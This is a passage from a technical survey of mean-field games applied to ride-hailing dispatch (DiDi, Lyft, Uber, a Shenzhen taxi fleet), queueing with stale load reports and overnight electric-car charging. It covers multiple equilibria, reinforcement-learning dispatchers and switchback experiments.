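$$m\log\Bigl(\sum_i c_i t_i x_i\Bigr) - \sum_i\int_0^{x_i} T_i(s)\,ds - \sum_{i\ne j} t_{ij}x_{ij},$$

where $m$ is the number of drivers, $c_i$ is a driver's pay per minute with a passenger, $t_i$ is the average trip time from region $i$, and $x_{ij}$ is the rate of empty moves from $i$ to $j$, each taking time $t_{ij}$. The only constraint is that as many drivers leave each region as arrive. The integrals play the same role as those in Beckmann's traffic objective, with the duration of a job in place of the travel time on a road.

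An equilibrium always exists in this model. If every $T_i$ rises with $x_i$, the objective is strictly concave and the equilibrium is unique. But $T_i$ can fall as more drivers become available, because the nearest idle driver is then closer to the passenger. This makes several equilibria possible, even in a single region.

For example, Li, Dimakis and Courcoubetis use basic values of 2 requests a minute per square kilometre, a car speed of 30 km/h, 10-minute trips, and an average of one minute before an unmatched passenger gives up. The platform always matches the nearest pair. If the density of idle drivers is $\mu$ per square kilometre, the average pick-up takes about $1/\sqrt\mu$ minutes. When passengers are in surplus, the same formula applies with the density of waiting passengers. With 25 drivers per square kilometre, serving every request keeps 20 busy with passengers and leaves 5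 to wait or drive to pick-ups. Solving the equations gives three equilibria.

| Idle drivers per km² | Waiting passengers per km² | Pick-up time | Requests served |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 minutes | 100% |
| 0.17 | 0 | 2.4 minutes | 100% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 3.2 minutes | 95% |

The third equilibrium is what economists call a wild goose chase. Drivers spend so long travelling to distant passengers that few are free, which makes the next pick-up distant too. The second equilibrium is unstable because a small drop in idle drivers lengthens pick-ups and ties up still more drivers.

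This example has several equilibria once there are more than 23 drivers per square kilometre. The paper's printed formula gives a threshold of 20.3 because it contains a factor of 1/3 where the underlying equation gives 3. The loss in the worst equilibrium is only 5%, but it can approach 100% as passengers become extremely impatient.

Li, Dimakis and Courcoubetis propose that the platform match drivers only with passengers within a distance limit, and adjust this limit to the supply of drivers. They prove that the limit that minimises waiting plus pick-up time makes $T_i$ rise with $x_i$, so only one equilibrium remains. In their calculations, no fixed limit did as well at every level of supply.

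The tests cover a single region, so drivers cannot choose where to work. The results support the matching rule but provide little evidence about how drivers reposition. The example also shows that a large fleet is not always enough for a mean-field model. A region of 100 square kilometres has 2,500 drivers, but in the third equilibrium the pick-up time depends on only about ten waiting passengers, a number that varies by about a third through chance alone.

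### Learning to dispatch with DiDi data

In *Efficient Ridesharing Order Dispatching with Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2019), each driver is an agent who chooses among nearby orders. The method is a form of mean-action Q-learning. During training, each agent's value network receives one measure of local competition, the ratio of drivers arriving in the neighbourhood to orders available there. After training, drivers act on their own location and the time, so the system does not need a central computer to assign orders.

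An agent's reward is the fare plus a term for the destination, which is positive if the destination has more orders than drivers and negative if it has fewer. Like the suburban bonus in the two-zone example, this term steers drivers towards places where they are scarce.

The first simulator divides a city into hexagons and uses three weeks of DiDi data, with about 7,000 drivers. Li, Qin and colleagues compared the method with three simple rules and a version whose agents learn without the competition ratio. The table gives the change relative to assigning orders at random.

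| Method | Total fares | Share of orders served |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest trips first | −4.6% | +3.2% |
| Highest fares first | +4.8% | −6.2% |
| Independent learning | +6.3% | +4.7% |
| Learning with the competition ratio | +7.8% | +5.4% |

The rule that favours high fares loses orders because long trips keep drivers busy and often end in quiet areas. Both learning methods raise fares and orders, and using the competition ratio raises fares by about 1.4% compared with independent learning.

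However, random assignment is a weak baseline. The second simulator, which uses exact locations and about 9,000 drivers, includes a stronger one that minimises the total pick-up distance across all drivers and orders at once. The method raised total fares by 0.32% over this baseline, or by 0.06% after counting passengers who cancel, and its pick-ups took 5.5% longer. The main argument for the method is therefore that it can work without central control.

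Another experiment compared rewards. Rewarding every agent with the average income of all drivers, which is the company's objective, did slightly worse than random assignment. With thousands of drivers, one agent's effect on the average is too small to learn from. Rewarding each agent with its own income did slightly better than random, and adding the destination term raised the gain to 3.0%. Individual incentives with a correction were easier to learn from than the shared goal, even though the agents were supposed to cooperate. Li, Qin and colleagues did not measure how much a driver could gain by deviating from the learned policy, so the experiments do not show whether selfish drivers would follow it.

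### Steering 18,000 cars in Shenzhen

Jusup and colleagues treat the fleet as a single control problem. Their simulation uses five weeks of 2016 taxi trajectories from Shenzhen and covers 16:00 to 22:00 in 20-minute steps. At each step, a neural network takes a car's position, the fleet's distribution and the current demand, and returns the probability that the car should move and the direction and distance to travel. Every car uses the same network, so changing the fleet size does not require retraining.

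The reward is high when many cars find passengers and free cars are spread out to match demand. On its own, this would draw cars away from quiet districts. Jusup and colleagues therefore require the distribution of free cars to have at least a given entropy, the same measure of spread that entropy regularization applies to actions. Raising the requirement from zero to half its maximum lowered the share of cars with passengers by less than 5% in the best case.

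Training took 25 to 40 minutes. The trained policy produced instructions for 18,000 cars in 15 seconds on an ordinary processor and in a fraction of a second on a graphics processor. Two conventional methods based on linear programming took 12 and 19 minutes, which is too long for a company that must update its decisions every 20 minutes.

The gain in service is less clear than the gain in speed. About 70% of cars stayed busy when none were repositioned, and neither linear program did better. Jusup and colleagues attribute this to balanced demand in the area they studied, where trips in one direction largely offset trips in the other. A city whose commuters all travel in the same direction would be a harder test.

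The fleet is large enough for the mean-field approximation to be plausible. The map has 471 usable zones, so there are about 38 cars per zone on average, and chance alone would typically change that number by about six. A fleet of 1,000 cars would have only about two per zone, and the predicted density would then be a poor guide to whether a passenger finds a car.

### What companies use on real streets

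None of the studies that propose the mean-field methods above tested them with real passengers. Several companies do run learned dispatchers, which estimate the value $V(s)$ of being a typical driver at a given place and time. This is one element they share with a mean-field game, where it is the representative player's value function.

Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, describe the version at Lyft. Every few seconds, the system collects all open requests and free drivers and chooses the set of matches with the highest total score. Leaving out cancellations, the score of a match is

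$$r + \gamma^d\,V(s') - V(s),$$

where $r$ is the fare, $d$ the length of the trip, $\gamma$ a discount factor, $s$ the driver's present situation and $s'$ the one at the destination. Suppose a driver's current position is worth 225. Ignoring the discount, a trip that pays 45 and ends at a place worth 200 scores 20, while a trip that pays 30 and ends at a place worth 230 scores 35. The cheaper trip is the better match because of where it leaves the driver.

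The system updates $V$ as trips and idle periods occur, and the new values change the next matches. Uber's *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance* describes a similar loop with weekly retraining. Each new value function changes where trips take drivers, which changes the data used to train the next one. This resembles policy iteration in a mean-field game, but the companies make the matches. Neither company checks whether a driver could earn more by refusing them.

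Experiments are also complicated because drivers affect one another. If Lyft had given the new system to half the drivers, it would have moved them around the city and changed the number of free cars around the other half. The companies therefore switched the system on and off for whole regions at a time, a design called a switchback experiment. At Lyft, most measures took two to three hours to settle after each switch, so the periods between switches had to be long and the test ran for weeks.

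Other live tests cover both value-based dispatch and different approaches. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports a test of DiDi's value-based dispatcher. *GenMatch* (2026) presents a neural network that produces the whole set of matches directly. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Marketplace Feedback for Objective-Weight Adaptation*, Wu, Hou and Xie (2026) describe a system at the delivery company DoorDash that treats stores as agents. Each store adjusts how strongly the dispatcher favours speed over combining several orders in one trip.

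| System | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DiDi | five cities, two weeks, switching every three hours | driver income up 1.3% |
| Lyft | most US cities, 2021 | 13% fewer requests without an available driver, 3% fewer rider cancellations |
| Uber | series of global switchback tests | driver earnings up 0.52%, rider cancellations down 2.2% |
| *GenMatch* | live comparison with an existing matching system | value of orders up 3.0% |
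| DoorDash | about 4,000 regions, two weeks | share of combined orders up 0.5 percentage points, courier time per order down 1.3 seconds |

These gains are small in percentage terms, but Azagirre and colleagues estimate that the change brings Lyft more than $30 million a year in additional revenue. In the DiDi test, the gains were mostly in the larger cities, and the smallest markets saw no change or a slight loss. This is what one would expect if a value function needs many drivers and trips in each area to be accurate.

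The tests also measure only short-run effects, because the system switches every few hours and drivers keep their existing habits. Over several months, drivers may learn where the new dispatcher sends good trips and wait there, and higher earnings may attract more drivers until earnings fall again. A mean-field game could in principle predict these changes, but the experiments were not designed to observe them.

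### Queues with old information

The question of who chooses also arises when many users share servers. Suppose 1,000 jobs arrive together at 100 identical servers that each handle one job at a time. The latest report, a few seconds old, shows ten servers empty and the other ninety with five jobs each.

If every job goes to one of the ten empty servers, each receives 100 jobs, and the average job has about 50 others ahead of it. The next report will list these servers as the busiest, so later jobs will go elsewhere. This is another form of the cycle of repeated best response. Fresher reports help because fewer jobs are then assigned using the same report.

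At the equilibrium, each empty server receives 19 jobs and each of the others receives nine. A job then has an average of nine jobs ahead of it on either kind of server, so switching would not shorten its expected wait. A single operator minimizing the average wait would send 14.5 jobs to each empty server and 9.5 to each of the others, which lowers the average number of jobs ahead from 9.0 to 8.9.

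The equilibrium is the right prediction when customers choose their own queue or separate firms share a cloud service. Inside one company's data centre, a load balancer can impose the operator's solution instead. In this example the two solutions differ by only about 1%, while both differ from the herd by more than fivefold, so anticipating the crowd matters far more than whether the problem is treated as a game or a control problem.

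With 1,000 jobs and random choices, the predicted numbers are accurate on average, but a server expected to receive nine jobs will often receive six or twelve. A dispatcher with up-to-date information could even out these differences, which a policy based only on the average report cannot do.

### Charging electric cars

Laurière and colleagues list ten papers that apply mean-field games to energy production and management. Overnight charging is a convenient example because many small users share a power supply and each can choose when to draw on it.

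Suppose other demand is 60, 40 and 50 megawatts in three consecutive hours of the night, and many electric cars need 60 megawatt-hours in total. The price in each hour is proportional to total demand. If all the cars charge in the second hour because it was the cheapest the night before, demand in that hour rises to 100 megawatts, making it the most expensive. At the equilibrium, the cars use 10, 30 and 20 megawatts, so total demand is 70 megawatts in every hour and no owner can save money by changing hours.

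In this case the equilibrium is also the planner's solution. If the price equals the cost of producing one more unit, each owner already pays the extra cost that their charging causes, and the potential of the game is minus the total cost of generation. The price plays the same role as the 0.10 toll in the two-road example. With a flat price, owners have no reason to avoid any hour, and most might plug in as soon as they get home.

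Electric cars probably fit the model's assumptions better than drivers do, because software can follow a price schedule exactly. Cars differ in departure time and battery size, so the model needs types for both. A car that must leave at five in the morning, for example, cannot charge during the last hour. A cold night raises demand everywhere at once, which is a form of common noise.

### Do drivers play an equilibrium?

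The assumption that agents are alike is weaker for people. In an example from Azagirre and colleagues, two drivers start in Oakland at seven in the morning, and one earns $300 while the other earns $150 because they take different numbers of trips or stop at different times. The value function records only the average, $225, which is adequate for comparing destinations but doesn't predict when either driver will stop. Lyft's full system also distinguishes types of vehicle, much as a game with several types of agent would.

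Shocks that affect the whole market, known as common noise, occur often. Around New Year's Eve in Miami, high demand and a shortage of drivers raised the value of a driver well above its level the previous week. A fixed policy learned from ordinary weeks would fail on such a night, however large the driver population. Lyft's system handles these shocks by updating its values continuously, and the policy for Shenzhen takes current demand as an input.

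It is harder to establish whether drivers play an equilibrium at all. Laurière and colleagues write that a Nash equilibrium assumes players are "all perfectly rational". In practice, a driver would need to know typical earnings in every district at every hour and how other drivers affect those earnings.

The two-zone condition could be tested by checking whether the value of being in one district exceeds the value of being in another by more than the cost of driving between them. At equilibrium it would not. A larger difference would mean that drivers were passing up money, through ignorance, habit or a wish to stay near home. Lyft's map of San Francisco at night shows high values only downtown, but Azagirre and colleagues do not compare the differences with the cost of driving there.

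Learned dispatchers have raised earnings by moving drivers, but this does not show whether the drivers were already playing an equilibrium either. In the two-zone example, every driver behaves rationally, and a company that directs them can still raise total fares by 1%. Gains of that size are therefore possible whether or not drivers play an equilibrium.
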